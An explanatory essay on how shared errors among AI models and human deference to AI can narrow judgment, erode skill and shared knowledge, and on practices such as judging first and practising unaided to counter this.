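Asking a second AI system helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose two systems are each right on 90 percent of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, they are right about 98.8 percent of the time when they agree. If they share half their errors, that falls to 94.4 percent, and if they share all of them, it falls to 90 percent.

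AI models share many errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Larger and more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. These models are older than today's, but the pattern is a reason not to assume that a better second system will be more independent. In Marcoccia and colleagues' later study, models from three leading companies all failed on the hardest film question.

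People who consult AI also make more similar decisions. Riva and colleagues describe an experiment in which 1,500 people made economic decisions with a chatbot's help. The chatbot brought the choices of people with opposite initial leanings closer together and made their answers more accurate where a right answer existed. Convergence therefore doesn't show that people were wrong to listen, but it leaves fewer people to disagree when the chatbot is wrong.

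The effect also depends on incentives. In two writing experiments in the same review, AI suggestions made individual stories more creative but more similar to one another, while rewarding originality led writers to copy fewer suggestions and produce more varied texts. Those texts were still less varied than texts written without AI.

### Whether shared knowledge could shrink

A person who works something out often leaves behind knowledge that others can use. Suppose a farmer can spend 10 hours learning about a crop disease, which will save her 12 hours of work and her neighbors 8, so she has good reason to learn. If an AI then gives her most of the advice she needs, learning may save her only 4 more hours. She will stop learning, although it would still save 12 hours in total, 4 for her and 8 for her neighbors, which is more than the 10 it takes.

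Riva and colleagues describe a 2026 economic model of a whole society by Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar. In the model, accurate AI recommendations can, under some conditions, lead people to put so little effort into learning that shared general knowledge erodes. People need that knowledge to make decisions about particular cases, so they could gain from AI advice at first and be worse off later.

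*The Capability Transfer* models this problem across two generations of workers. In the model, people become experts by practicing without assistance on work that the tool can't do. The older workers learned before the tool existed, so a company may notice nothing wrong until they retire and younger workers have to replace them.

Both are theoretical possibilities, and nobody has observed such a collapse. The outcome depends partly on whether AI can produce new general knowledge. AI systems have recently proved important theorems, so shared knowledge can grow, at least in mathematics, without people working everything out themselves. People would still need enough skill to understand and use what the systems find.

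The closest large-scale evidence is about the variety of knowledge rather than the amount. Riva and colleagues cite an analysis of 41.3 million scientific papers, which found that scientists who adopted AI tools published more and were cited more, while research using AI became concentrated on topics with plentiful data. The analysis covers decades of different AI tools, so it can't show that deferring to chatbots has the same effect.

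### When to judge first and when to practice unaided

A person who wants right answers now and skill later can often get both by writing down her own answer before looking at the system's. If she then follows the system, she loses some time but no accuracy, and she gets practice and can immediately compare her answer with the system's. She may cling to her first answer, though, as many people did in the advice experiments. She can guard against this by deciding beforehand how sure she must be to overrule the system.

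Forming a judgment before seeing the AI's answer is most useful to people who are still learning and to people whose answers others will combine with the AI's. Riva and colleagues suggest that people first try a task unaided when they are building competence, and warn that in other cases this may only slow work down. For example, a programmer who has written the same kind of routine many times learns little by writing it again before asking the AI.

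A group doesn't need separate judgments on every case either. A hospital could have doctors read a random sample of scans before they see the system's answers, and record how often they disagree with it. With the accuracies in the example and independent errors, a doctor would disagree with the system on 30 percent of scans, rising to 40 percent if the system's accuracy fell to 70 percent. A few hundred scans would usually be enough to notice the change, even before anyone knew which readings were right.

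Practicing entirely without the system makes sense for skills that people will need suddenly when it fails. A doctor who works unaided on real patients makes 15 more mistakes per 100 cases than she would by following the system, so she should practice on old cases with known diagnoses, as pilots rehearse emergencies in simulators. Old cases also let her check her answers immediately, which she often can't do with a new patient.

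Nobody knows how much practice is enough, so employers should test people without AI from time to time and give them more practice if their scores fall. Ordinary work can't replace these tests because, as Yao (2026) points out in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, two programmers can produce the same work with AI but differ in how much they have learned. Yao followed 10,419 users of a programming site, and the results suggest that supervised contests without AI help reveal this difference.

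Better-designed tools may reduce the need for deliberate practice. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), learners received feedback that led them to take fewer finished answers from an AI. On a later unaided test, they did about as well as people who had never had the AI. The feedback prevented a loss of skill but produced no gain over learning without AI. Preventing the loss may be enough for a doctor who must be able to work alone. A driver can let her map-reading skills decline, because if her navigation app fails, she will usually just arrive late.
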